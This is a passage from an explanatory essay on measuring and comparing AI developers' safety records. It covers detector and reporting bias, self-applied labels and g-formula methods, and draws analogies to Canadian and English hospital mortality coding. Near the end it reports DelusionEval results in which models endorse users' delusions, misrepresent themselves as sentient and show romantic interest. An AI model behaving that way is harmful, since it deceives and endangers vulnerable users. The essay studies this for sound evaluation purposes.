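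Length control is easiest to defend when extra length changes the judge's opinion without making the answer better, because it then corrects a measurement error. The same reasoning applies to safety records when a detector of harmful replies flags long replies more often than short ones with the same content. The analyst should fix the detector if possible, and otherwise adjust for length. But if longer replies actually injure more people, there is no measurement error to correct, and the comparison should include the extra injuries.

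### Products that turn people away

Rules about access change a safety record without changing the product at all. Suppose product E admits minors, who make up 20% of its 100,000 users, while product F has 100,000 users and admits only adults. On both products, the risk of harm is 10 in 10,000 for minors and 2 in 10,000 for adults. (For minors on F, this is the risk they would face if F let them in.)

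| | Product E | Product F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minors | 20,000 | 0 |
| Harms among minors | 20 | 0 |
| Adults | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Harms among adults | 16 | 20 |
| Harms in all | 36 | 20 |

E's raw rate is 1.8 times F's. F has no minors, so adjusting for age can compare only adults, whose rates are the same on both products (a ratio of 1.0). An adult choosing between the products needs the adjusted ratio, but it doesn't reflect how much F lowers its raw rate through its rule excluding minors.

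F does get credit if the question is how much harm happens on each company's product. If F had also admitted 20,000 minors, it would have had 40 harms instead of 20. But a regulator probably wants to know whether the rule protects minors, which depends on what they do after F turns them away.

| What the 20,000 minors do | Their risk | Harms among them | Effect of F's rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use F, because it has no age rule | 10 in 10,000 | 20 | – |
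| Use a riskier product | 15 in 10,000 | 30 | 10 more |
| Use E | 10 in 10,000 | 20 | None |
| Use no such product | 3 in 10,000 | 6 | 14 fewer |

If the minors F refuses all use the riskier product, F's record improves by 20 harms while the minors suffer 10 more. If they all go to E, the rule moves 20 harms from F's record to E's and protects nobody. If some use the riskier product and the rest use nothing, the rule reduces harm as long as fewer than about 58% choose the riskier product. So a comparison can properly credit F with protecting minors only if it counts harm to everyone who wanted to use F, including the people it refused.

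Some users also get around age rules. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four companies they studied verified age at sign-up. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults but asks for proof only if it later sees signs that a user is under 18. OpenAI and Meta admit teenagers and try to infer which users they are, while Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13. None of the companies discloses error rates for these age estimates.

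Such errors can distort even a comparison limited to adults. Suppose 5,000 of F's 100,000 users are minors who gave a false date of birth. F would then have 24 harms, all apparently among adults, for a rate of 2.4 in 10,000. E's rate for adults would still be 2.0 in 10,000, so F would look 20% worse for adults even though it is just as safe for them.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that four apps lacked robust age checks between July and September 2025. They were Character.AI, a popular app for talking to invented characters, and three smaller rivals, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Character.AI later changed its rules to restrict under-18s' access to open-ended chat with its characters, and told the regulator about improvements to its age checks.

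If the restriction works, Character.AI's count of harm to minors from open-ended chat should fall, just as F's would. That would be a real drop in harm from the company's product, but it would not show that the teenagers or the remaining adults were any safer. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 5% had ever used Character.AI, or about 125,000 children if the figure holds for the whole country. No more than 1% had used any one of the three rivals, but 79% had used some kind of AI companion or assistant, so a teenager who loses access to one app has many others to try.

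Some of those others were probably worse. During the period eSafety examined, Character.AI directed users to help when it detected messages about self-harm, and the other three didn't. Chai has since said that it is improving how it handles some harmful requests. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, which should cut its Australian record to almost nothing, but that record won't show what its users did next. The survey doesn't follow individual children from one app to another. To find out whether Character.AI's restriction protected them, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers before and after it, count harm wherever it happened, and compare them with similar teenagers whom the restriction didn't affect.

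### Driverless cars

The operators of driverless taxis also limit who and what their cars encounter, because they choose the cities and roads where the cars drive and can stop the service in bad weather. Human drivers as a group drive nearly everywhere, so their overall crash rate is a poor benchmark for these taxis.

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive half their miles on each, for an average of 2.5. A driverless fleet that uses only city streets has 2 per million miles. It looks 20% safer than the human average, but it is 50% safer than humans on city streets. The error can also favour the fleet. A fleet that used only motorways and had 0.9 injury crashes per million miles would look 64% safer than the human average, but it would be only 10% safer than humans on motorways.

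Matching the human benchmark to place and road type removes this distortion, but not differences in weather. Suppose that on the same city streets people have 4 crashes per million miles in dry weather and 12 in heavy rain, and do a tenth of their driving in heavy rain, so that they average 4.8. A fleet that stops in heavy rain and has 4 crashes per million miles will look 17% safer, even though it is no safer than people driving in dry weather. Its passengers may still need to travel when it stops, and if they go by ordinary car they face the higher risk, which puts them in the same position as the minors whom F turned away.

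Road type is usually fair to match on, because a street was dangerous or quiet before the driverless car arrived. But the car can also choose its route. Suppose a person would drive 5 miles on a busy road with 4 crashes per million miles, and the car takes a 6-mile route on quiet streets with 2 crashes per million miles. If both drive equally well on any given road, matching by road type makes them look equally safe, even though a million such trips would produce 20 crashes with the human driver and 12 with the car. To credit the car for the safer route, an analyst should match trips by when and where they start and where they end, which the passenger decides, rather than by the roads taken.

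## When the developer decides what gets recorded

The comparisons so far have mostly taken the count of harms as given. But a developer learns about harm from the conversations its software flags, the complaints people send and the accounts that stay open long enough to study. Each source contains only some of the cases, and the developer influences which ones.

### Flagged conversations

Suppose two products, R and S, each have 1,000 severe cases and 9,000 mild ones per million conversations. Both companies' detectors flag 90% of the severe cases. R's detector also flags 50% of the mild ones, while S's flags 10%. Neither detector flags anything harmless.

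| | R | S | R divided by S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Mild cases | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1.0 |
| Severe cases flagged | 900 | 900 | 1.0 |
| Mild cases flagged | 4,500 | 900 | 5.0 |
| Flags in all | 5,400 | 1,800 | 3.0 |
| Severe cases as a share of flags | 16.7% | 50% | 0.33 |

Products R and S are equally safe and differ only in that R's detector flags mild cases more readily. As a result, R looks three times worse by the number of flags, while S looks three times worse by the share of flags that are severe.

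```
developer's detector  -->  flag  <--  severity of the case
```

Whether a case is flagged is a collider, because it depends on both the detector and the severity of the case. Among all 20,000 cases, severity is unrelated to the product. Among flagged cases, those from S are more likely to be severe because its detector misses most of the mild ones. A broader detector therefore makes a developer look worse by number of flagged cases but better by average severity, and a company could truthfully publish whichever figure makes it look better.

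Counting just the severe flags compares the products correctly here, at 900 each, but only because both detectors catch the same share of severe cases. If S's detector caught 45% of them, S would report 450 and look twice as safe as R. Nobody can tell from the flags alone how many cases a detector missed.

Each detector misses 100 severe cases among nearly a million unflagged conversations, so an auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random from each product will find only about one severe case in each. The same reading should turn up about 45 missed mild cases on R and 81 on S, which is enough to show that S's detector is less sensitive. To learn about severe cases, the auditor should read more of the conversations that the detector scored just below its threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

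### Reports, bans and people who leave

The same structure appears when the data contain only reported incidents, accounts that nobody has banned, or people who still use the product.

```
developer's fame         -->  harm reported       <--  severity of the harm
developer's enforcement  -->  account still open  <--  user's misuse
product's appeal         -->  user still present  <--  user's distress
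```

Suppose a famous developer and an obscure one each cause 100 severe harms and 900 mild ones. People report 50% of the famous developer's severe harms and 10% of its mild ones, but only 20% and 1% of the obscure developer's. The famous developer then has 140 reports and the obscure one has 29, so the famous one looks nearly five times as harmful. But severe harms make up 36% of the famous developer's reports and 69% of the obscure one's, so the obscure developer would look worse in a ranking by average severity. A prominent "report a problem" button could affect reporting in much the same way as fame.

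Bans can also bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose two products are used to do equal harm, with 1,000 users of each harming someone. Afterwards, too late to prevent any of that harm, a strict company bans 800 of its harmful users and a lenient company bans 200. An analyst who studies only open accounts will find 200 harmful users on the strict company's product and 800 on the lenient company's, so the strict company will look four times as safe. An analyst who treats bans as a measure of misuse will conclude that it is four times as dangerous. Earlier bans might have prevented some harm, and an analyst can credit a company for that by counting all the harm caused by each product's original users, including users who were later banned.

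When people choose to leave, the direction of the error depends on who leaves. Suppose 1,000 people start using each of two companion apps, and 100 on each become seriously distressed. On the first app, 60% of the distressed people quit before a survey at the end of the year, along with 20% of the others. On the second, 10% of the distressed people quit, along with 50% of the others. The survey finds distress in 40 of the first app's 760 remaining users (5.3%) and in 90 of the second's 540 (16.7%). The first app looks about three times as safe because it lost most of its distressed users. Users who die also drop out of the survey, so a product that contributed to deaths could in principle look safer as a result. Following everyone who started, including those who left, avoids this error.

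### Two studies of public incident data

Public databases don't rely on a company's own detector, but they are still biased by which harms get reported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat incident counts as a noisy signal, as health agencies treat case counts during an epidemic. A count depends on how often a system causes harm per unit of use, how much people use it and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The researchers try to correct for use, media attention and reporting delays, then judge which of six phases a type of harm is in, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

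They could check the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press coverage, had at most 4 incidents a month over the period they compared, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for a delay of two months. When the researchers assigned each month to a phase using each source separately, the sources agreed 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. (The paper counts 85 overlapping months, but the dates it gives span only 74, so the exact figures need some caution.)

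This tests whether press-based counts track an industry's collisions over time, not whether they rank companies correctly. But if the counts barely track collisions across a whole industry, there is little reason to trust small differences between two companies' counts in that industry.

The individual reports were more useful than the totals. Abraham and colleagues used them to identify Waymo's first reported incident in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. But to interpret changes in the number of incidents, they assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so that changes come mainly from the number of miles driven. That assumption may be reasonable for spotting growth in an industry, but a comparison between developers has to allow for the possibility that one of them made its product worse.

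For deepfakes, the researchers had no measure like mileage to divide by, so they estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight open-source tools on GitHub. As they acknowledge, the results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use. The study can support a judgement that a type of harm is spreading, particularly when experts who know the industry interpret the data. It doesn't classify developers and gives no basis for ranking them.

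Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, ask whether harm is growing as fast as use. They built an incident index from four series:

- publicly reported incidents
- OpenAI's disclosures about content moderation and its reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports to the same centre
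- lawsuits involving generative AI

The incident index averages the series after dividing each by its 2023 value, where one existed. From 2023 to 2025 the index grew 3.8-fold, while a similar index of use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level.

Public incidents might have grown slowly only because journalists stopped covering routine failures, and Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is getting worse. But this could explain the entire fall only if the share of incidents that enter the index had dropped by about 80% in two years. That would be a very large change, so it is plausible that use has grown faster than harm. This finding also held when the researchers removed any single series. When they removed both public incidents and lawsuits, however, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, the ratio rose sharply. They attribute this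 partly to missing data for 2023.

A deeper problem with the disclosures is that a company that invests more in detection finds more violations. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about an eighth. If OpenAI caught the same share of violations in both years, violations per message also fell by an eighth. Violations per message fell by more than half if its detectors became twice as sensitive, but rose by 75% if they became half as sensitive.

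One product decision can dominate such a series. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature called discoverable links and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues sensibly left them out of the total, but they could do so only because OpenAI had listed them separately.

The index combines harms that happened, misuse that a company stopped and allegations that no court has yet decided. A ban raises it even when the ban prevented the harm. Dividing each series by its starting value removes differences in level between companies. Trout and colleagues also combined each company's channels into one series, partly to keep any one provider from dominating the average. The index gives some support to claims about the industry's overall trend, but an analyst who used its components to compare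 Anthropic's bans with OpenAI's moderation actions would be comparing two enforcement policies.

### What hospitals write down

An organization being measured can also influence the variables used for adjustment. The best-documented case concerns palliative care, which aims to make patients comfortable instead of curing them. A patient admitted to die comfortably shouldn't count against the hospital, so some hospital comparisons leave such patients out and others adjust for them. Both methods rely on the hospital's own records of who these patients are.

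Canada publishes a hospital standardised mortality ratio, which is the ratio of actual to expected deaths multiplied by 100. It excludes patients whose main reason for being in hospital was palliative care. Suppose a hospital would record 120 deaths against 100 expected, a ratio of 120, but staff reclassify 20 of those patients as palliative shortly before they die. If their predicted risk of death averaged 40%, this removes 20 actual deaths and 8 expected ones from the calculation. The ratio falls to 100 / 92 × 100, or about 109, with no change in anyone's care.

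The label can hide a death that the hospital caused. If a patient has a stroke during a routine operation and the doctors and family then agree on comfort care alone, recording palliative care as the main reason for the stay removes the death from the ratio. Honest staff may also disagree about whom to label. James Downar and colleagues, who reviewed the Canadian experience, explain that "palliative" is hard to define and to apply consistently.

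In *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox (2012) used records of 12.6 million discharges from 606 hospitals outside Quebec to examine what happened after Canada decided in 2007 to publish the ratios. The national ratio fell by 8.55 points between 2004–06 and 2008–10, which officials could present as evidence that publication had improved care. Palliative coding rose sharply over the same period. An index of actual to expected palliative cases, adjusted for patients' age, metastatic cancer and other factors, rose from 100 to almost 149.

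The researchers then recalculated the mortality ratio with palliative patients included. Many of these patients had no other diagnosis that could be used to estimate their risk, so the researchers couldn't do this exactly and tried several methods. The ratio would have fallen by at most 6.35 points, and by one method it would have risen by 2.30. The apparent improvement was 8.55 points, which suggests that the additional coding accounted for at least a quarter of it, although Chong and colleagues warn that the two versions of the ratio are not strictly comparable.

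The effect was much larger at some hospitals. In the last year of the study, including palliative patients made the ratio at least 10 points worse at 6 of the 84 hospitals large enough to have published results. The palliative-coding index averaged 347 at those six, compared with 140 at the others.

Much of the increase in coding probably had nothing to do with publication. At hospitals with published ratios, the share of patients with a palliative code rose from 1.67% to 3.40%, or 1.73 percentage points. At hospitals without them, it rose from 1.78% to 3.18%, or 1.40 points. If the second group shows what would have happened without publication, then publication explains only about 0.3 points of the rise in the first. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to use patient numbers to infer which hospitals had published ratios, and smaller hospitals may also have felt some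 pressure. Other possible causes of the rise are the new national coding guidelines, which came out in 2006, shortly before the plan to publish, and an increase in palliative care itself.

The distortion occurs whether or not anyone meant to cheat. Even if coding changed because the guidelines improved, the fall in the ratio would overstate the improvement in care. Intent matters mainly for deciding whom to blame and for predicting whether the problem will return under a new definition.

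England's official measure of hospital mortality, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), counts deaths in hospital and within 30 days after discharge, and doesn't adjust for palliative care. NHS England's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains that hospital trusts differ considerably in how they record palliative care. Alongside the SHMI, NHS England publishes the percentages of each trust's patients and deaths that have a palliative care code, so readers can take them into account without the coding changing the result.

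Under this policy, a trust that really admits more dying patients will look worse. For years the company Telstra Health UK took the opposite risk and adjusted for palliative care in its rival English measure. Its *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022) reports that the share of patients with the palliative care code ranged from 0.9% to 5.7% across the country, and that trusts with a palliative team on site were more likely to record it. When the company's analysts tried leaving the code out, the model's predictions got worse for every group of diagnoses, and they recommended keeping it.

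They had also considered counting only codes from the first episode of care. For the conditions in the measure, this would have cut the share of patients with the code in 2021/22 from 2.8% to 1.5%, so nearly half of these patients received the code only later in their stay. But the gap between the trusts with the highest and lowest shares remained 2.6 percentage points. A rule about timing can exclude labels that result from a hospital's own care, but it doesn't make hospitals apply them consistently.

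The company later reversed its decision and announced that its new measure excluded palliative care because of potential inconsistencies and biases (Telstra Health, 2024). In a sponsored article, Telstra Health UK says that an outside reviewer, Simon Jones, had advised that removing it would be fairer, although an unbiased record of palliative care would have been valuable. The palliative care code predicted deaths well in both 2022 and 2024, but by 2024 the company gave more weight to the fact that the hospitals being compared were supplying it.

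### Developers' own labels

AI developers use classifiers to estimate whether a user is a child, is in distress or intends to misuse the product. The resulting labels are often the only ones available to an analyst who wants to adjust for case mix. As with the palliative code, the company being compared decides how to define the labels, how sensitive to make the classifiers and when to apply them.

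Suppose two developers each have 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 were in severe distress before first use. The risk of harm on both products is 20 in 10,000 for those users and 1 in 10,000 for the rest, so each developer has 29 harms. The first developer's classifier labels only the 10,000 distressed users as distressed. The second developer's classifier labels those 10,000 correctly but also labels another 10,000 who were not in distress.

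| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users labelled as distressed | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harms | 29 | 29 |
| Expected harms, using the labels | 22.7 | 35.3 |
| Actual divided by expected | 1.28 | 0.82 |

An analyst who pools the two products finds 41 harms among the 30,000 people with the label, or 13.7 per 10,000, and 1 per 10,000 among everyone else. Those rates produce the expected numbers in the table. The second developer seems to have 18% fewer harms than expected, and the first seems to have 28% more, even though the products are equally safe and the first developer's labels are perfect. The second developer's loose labels lower the estimated risk for everyone with the label, which makes the first developer look less safe than it is.

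The second developer may have acted in good faith. Hospitals with a palliative team record more palliative care, and a company with a large mental-health team may likewise recognise more distress. It may also choose a sensitive classifier so that it can offer help to more people. But if a comparison rewards broad labels, every company has a reason to broaden them.

Labels of intent can do more damage, because a company may use them to exclude cases altogether. If it classes a conversation as deliberate misuse and leaves misuse out of its published rate, the harm disappears from the record, like a Canadian palliative death. The user may really have intended misuse, but the company should still publish the number of excluded harms and the rate with them included, so that readers can see how much the exclusion changes the rate.

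### Common definitions, outside audit and shared samples

Common definitions are the simplest remedy. Abraham and colleagues recommend a standard classification of incidents and mandatory reporting with clear triggers. Deadlines would range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with policyholders' private data. The private data would help because an injured person can make a claim even when the developer's detector missed the harm.

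Developers should also date their definitions. Chong and colleagues note that England broadened its definition of palliative care in 2007 and narrowed it in 2010, and that the share of deaths with a palliative code rose and then fell accordingly. A developer that changes its definition of distress should apply the old and new versions to the same month of conversations and publish both results. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in the recorded level of distress reflects a change in users or the new definition.

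Mandatory reporting may discourage a company from looking for harms, because it can report only the ones it knows about. Abraham and colleagues suggest legal protections for companies that disclose near misses. These would reduce the incentive not to look, but a company that is worse at detecting harms would still report fewer of them.

Shared samples deal with this more directly. An independent body could assemble a set of conversations, have people label them and run every developer's detector on the same set. For R and S, suppose the set contains 500 severe cases and 500 mild ones. R's detector flags 450 and 250 of them, and S's flags 450 and 50. Dividing each product's flagged cases by these detection rates gives

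R: 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 severe cases and 4,500 / 0.5 = 9,000 mild ones

S: 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 severe cases and 900 / 0.1 = 9,000 mild ones

The false threefold difference is gone. Some uncertainty remains: with only 50 of 500 mild cases flagged, S's true number of mild cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 7,000 to 11,700. The detection rates must also hold for each product's real conversations. A detector that works well on short English messages may miss far more on a companion app whose users write long messages in Portuguese, so the set should include material from every product. If privacy rules prevent companies from sharing conversations, an auditor could run the same detector inside each company and take out only the totals.

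The labels used for adjustment can be wrong, so they need checking as well as the detectors. Canadian experience suggests that even a basic review is worthwhile. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, reported in 2011 that two health authorities had reviewed the charts of recent deaths because of their mortality ratios, and both found coding problems.

For AI products, an auditor could draw 400 users at random from those the second developer labelled as distressed, and compare each label with what the person said at first use. About half of the labels would turn out to be unsupported, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Correcting for this would bring the developer's expected harms back to about 29 and both ratios close to 1.0. The auditor should also check some users without the label, in case the other classifier missed people. Reviewers shouldn't know which users later came to harm,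 since someone who knows that a person died is likely to see more distress in their first message.

If a company refuses such an audit, the analyst can leave the company's label out of the adjustment and publish the result alongside the share of users who have that label. NHS England does the same with palliative care.

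## Estimating and reporting the comparison

Even with complete records and honest labels, conversations are hard to compare because the user and the model keep influencing each other. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a researcher randomly assigns people to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. One participant, a therapist, calms the conversation down. Another, an internet troll, replies with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily nastier. The random assignment lets the researcher estimate how the uncivil chatbot affects people on average, but comparing the nasty conversations with the calm ones would largely mean comparing trolls with therapists.

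### Feedback between user and model

The same problem arises inside a single conversation. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether cautious replies prevent harm. A user's message depends partly on the model's previous reply. The message also predicts harm and affects the model's next reply, since a model is more likely to be cautious with someone who sounds distressed.

```
first reply  -->  user's next message  -->  second reply  -->  harm
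                  user's next message  -------------------->  harm
```

The user's message mediates the first reply's effect and confounds the second reply's effect, so an ordinary regression fails whether or not it includes the message. If the analyst leaves the message out, cautious second replies look dangerous because distressed people get more of them. If the analyst includes it, the estimate omits any good the first reply did by calming the user. *Time-Varying Confounding* (Cintron, Glymour and Matthay, 2021) adds that such a variable can also be a collider. The message would be one if something unrecorded, such as a bad day at work, affected both the message and the harm.

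Medical researchers have the same problem with treatments that doctors adjust over time. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's count of CD4 immune cells predicted both survival and whether the patient would get the drug, but earlier doses had already changed the count.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) shows how large the error can be. It uses invented data on 15,000 people who could receive a treatment at two points in time, so the true risks are known. Between those points, some people develop what we can call a warning sign. Early treatment cuts the share who develop it from 60% to 20%, and people who have it are more likely to get the later treatment.

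| Method | Risk if never treated | Risk if treated both times | Apparent effect of treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truth | 66% | 48% | 18 points lower |
| Warning sign left out | 39% | 51% | 12 points higher |
| Ordinary adjustment for the warning sign | 59% | 59% | None |

A helpful treatment looks harmful in one analysis and useless in the other. If the treatment were a cautious reply and the warning sign were a distressed message, a company that relied on either analysis might train its model to be less cautious.

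This problem often doesn't arise in comparisons between whole products. If everyone stays with the product they started on, nothing in the conversation can affect which product they use, so adjusting for differences that existed before first use is enough. The problem does arise when people switch products partway through, or when a company moves troubled conversations to a different model.

### The g-formula

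James Robins published a solution in 1986, which statisticians call the g-formula. For two stages it is

P(Y under a) = Σ P(Y | a, l1, l2) × P(l2 | a, l1) × P(l1).

- Y is the harm, and a is the product.
- P(Y under a) is the share of people who would come to harm if everyone used product a throughout.
- l1 is the user's condition on arrival, such as calm or distressed, and P(l1) is the share of users in that condition.
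- l2 is what happens next, such as whether the user's distress escalates. P(l2 | a, l1) is how often it happens on product a to users who arrived in condition l1.
- P(Y | a, l1, l2) is the share who come to harm on product a, given both l1 and l2.
- Σ means adding up the results for every combination of l1 and l2.

In a new example, 20% of assistant A's users arrive distressed, compared with 50% of assistant B's. On A, distress escalates in 10% of calm users and 30% of distressed ones. On B, it escalates in 20% of calm users and 60% of distressed ones. On both products, harm follows in 2% of conversations where distress escalated and in 0.1% of the others.

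A's overall harm rate is 0.366% and B's is 0.86%, so the raw ratio of B to A is 2.35. To compare the products on the same mix of users, we apply A's mix (80% calm and 20% distressed) to both.

| Arrival and what follows | Contribution to harm on A | Contribution to harm on B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calm, no escalation | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.072% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.064% |
| Calm, escalation | 0.8 × 0.1 × 2% = 0.160% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 2% = 0.320% |
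| Distressed, no escalation | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.014% | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1% = 0.008% |
| Distressed, escalation | 0.2 × 0.3 × 2% = 0.120% | 0.2 × 0.6 × 2% = 0.240% |
| Total | 0.366% | 0.632% |

The ratio is now 1.73. Each product keeps its own escalation rates, so the ratio still includes the effect of B making distress escalate twice as often. If we gave both products the same escalation rates, the ratio would be 1.0.

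The formula becomes more useful than stratifying by distress on arrival when people switch products. Suppose 100,000 people start on each product, half of those whose distress escalates on A move to B before any harm occurs, and their risk stays the same after the move. If an analyst counts each harm against the product in use at the time, B looks 3.8 times as harmful as A. Adjusting for distress on arrival reduces the ratio only to 3.0, because B now has many people whose distress escalated on A. Adjusting for escalation as well reduces it to 1.0, which attributes none of the excess harm to B.

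The g-formula still gives 1.73. It uses the escalation rates from everyone who started on a product and the harm rates from those who stayed on it. Counting every harm against the product a person started on would give the same answer here, but it would include the other product's effect on people who switched. If B had made people who switched from A worse, the added harm would be counted against A.

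A real conversation can have hundreds of stages, so analysts fit a model that predicts each stage from the earlier ones and use it to simulate what would happen on each product. The *gfoRmula* package for the statistical language R does this.

### Weighting

We can also reweight the users instead of predicting what happens to them. In the example without switching, we can make B's users resemble A's by counting each calm user 1.6 times (80% divided by 50%) and each distressed user 0.4 times (20% divided by 50%). B's weighted harm rate is 0.632%, as before, and we didn't need to know anything about escalation.

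When users switch, those who stayed must also represent those who left. Half of the people whose distress escalated on A moved away, so each one who remained counts twice. In general, a person's weight is 1 divided by the probability of receiving what they received, given their history until then. If there are several stages, the analyst multiplies the probabilities together. Shinozaki and Suzuki's data contain 630 people who never had treatment despite the warning sign, and each counts about 14 times because such people are rare. The weighted data give the true risks of 66% and 48%.

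The g-formula needs a good model of how users' conditions change and who comes to harm, while weighting needs a good model of who uses which product and when they switch. When Shinozaki and Suzuki deliberately used too simple a model for the weights, the estimated benefit of treatment fell from 18 points to 16. Very large weights are also a problem. If only 1 in 1,000 people stayed on A after their distress escalated, a single harm among them would count as 1,000. Cintron and colleagues recommend considering "doubly robust" methods, which combine both kinds of model and give an unbiased answer if either one is right.

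### What both methods assume

Neither the g-formula nor weighting can make up for missing information. *PROTECT-Preterm*, the protocol for a study of probiotics in very premature babies, lists five assumptions behind the g-formula: researchers have measured all the relevant confounders, every strategy they compare is common enough in the data, the strategies are well defined, the statistical models are correct, and one baby's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Weighting needs the same assumptions but relies on different models.

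Measuring confounders is usually the weakest part of comparing AI products. It is easier for questions about individual replies. A doctor may react to something that nobody wrote down, but a model's reply can depend only on what the system gave the model, plus chance. An analyst who has the full conversation, the hidden instructions and any stored memories therefore has everything that could have influenced both the reply and the harm. Fresh and Shin are more pessimistic, because the histories available to researchers may omit important facts about the user.

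Another problem, even with a complete log, is that hardly any two conversations are alike. To learn what a different reply would have done, the analyst needs other people who had the same history and got that reply, and there usually aren't any. In *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024) face the same difficulty in studying how people edit a model's text, since most possible edits never occur. They propose measuring the effect of a small shift in style, such as making the text slightly more formal, because a person can do that to almost any text.

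A safety analyst could similarly sort replies by whether they discourage self-harm. But replies that discourage self-harm may also be longer, warmer or more expert, and any of these features could be the one that helps. Fresh and Shin show that this problem remains even if a researcher assigns the messages at random. So describing replies more broadly makes it easier to find comparable cases, but harder to tell which feature made the difference.

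Products need to stay the same long enough to compare. If a company replaces its model in the middle of a study, "using B for a year" refers to two different products. A system that learns from one user's conversations and changes how it responds to the next also breaks the assumption that people's outcomes don't affect one another.

### Random assignment, simulation and replay

A researcher who can design a study in advance can avoid much of this. The main designs differ in where the user's next message comes from.

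| Design | Who writes the next message | What the design measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A real person answering this model | The total effect of using one product instead of another |
| Simulated users | Another model answering this model | The total effect on the simulated users |
| Replay | A real person who was answering some earlier model | The quality of the next reply, with the history held fixed |

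Random assignment is the best of these for comparing developers. It makes the groups alike at the start, and the researcher doesn't have to model the conversation. But harm is rare, so trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.366% and 0.632%, a trial would need about 11,000 people per product. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would need about 1.1 million per product. Researchers would also struggle to justify assigning people in severe distress to a product they suspect is worse. A trial can measure a more common outcome instead, such as loneliness, but then researchers have to show that the outcome leads to serious harm.

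Testing with simulated users costs little and hurts nobody. The tester can give every product identical users and let each model's replies shape the conversation, as Transluce did in the tests described earlier. In terms of the g-formula, the simulator supplies the escalation rates, so the result is only as good as the simulator's imitation of people. If simulated users escalated half as often as real ones on both A and B, the ratio would be 1.57 instead of 1.73. Errors that differ between products would be worse. For example, a simulator might respond realistically to blunt refusals but not to flattery, which would make the product that flatters its users look safer than it is.

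### DelusionEval

A replay uses the words of real people. *DelusionEval*, which appeared in August 2026, is the most detailed example for conversations about delusions. Moore and colleagues built it from chat logs they had already collected, using material from 18 people. They selected 677 stretches of conversation (589 unique), averaging about 19 messages each.

At each user message, the test gives a model the original conversation up to that point and asks for a reply. Another model judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The test then discards the reply and moves to the next user message in the original conversation, so the model never sees how the person would have responded to its reply.

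The models differ a great deal, as the table shows for four of the 16 behaviours. Each figure is the percentage of a model's replies that showed the behaviour. A high figure is bad in the first three columns and good in the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Shows romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
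| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Replies in the original chats | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

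The last row is a poor baseline for judging progress. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions far less often when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked these stretches for their harmful behaviours, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply tends to be better. The original app may also have had instructions or memories that the test lacked. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the new run of GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6% of its replies and GPT-4o in 50.3%, a gap of 34.7 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6).

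Some of the other results are based on very few people. The conversations used to test whether a model facilitates self-harm came from five participants, and those about romantic interest came from six.

A replay can't show how a model steers the user, which is its main limitation for comparing developers. If a model gently challenges a delusion, the next message in the test is still the one the person wrote to a chatbot that had encouraged the delusion. The results therefore don't reflect whether the model would have calmed the person down early or made things worse. For assistants A and B, a replay might show that B's replies are more encouraging, but it couldn't show that distress would escalate in 28% of the same users on B and 14% on A.

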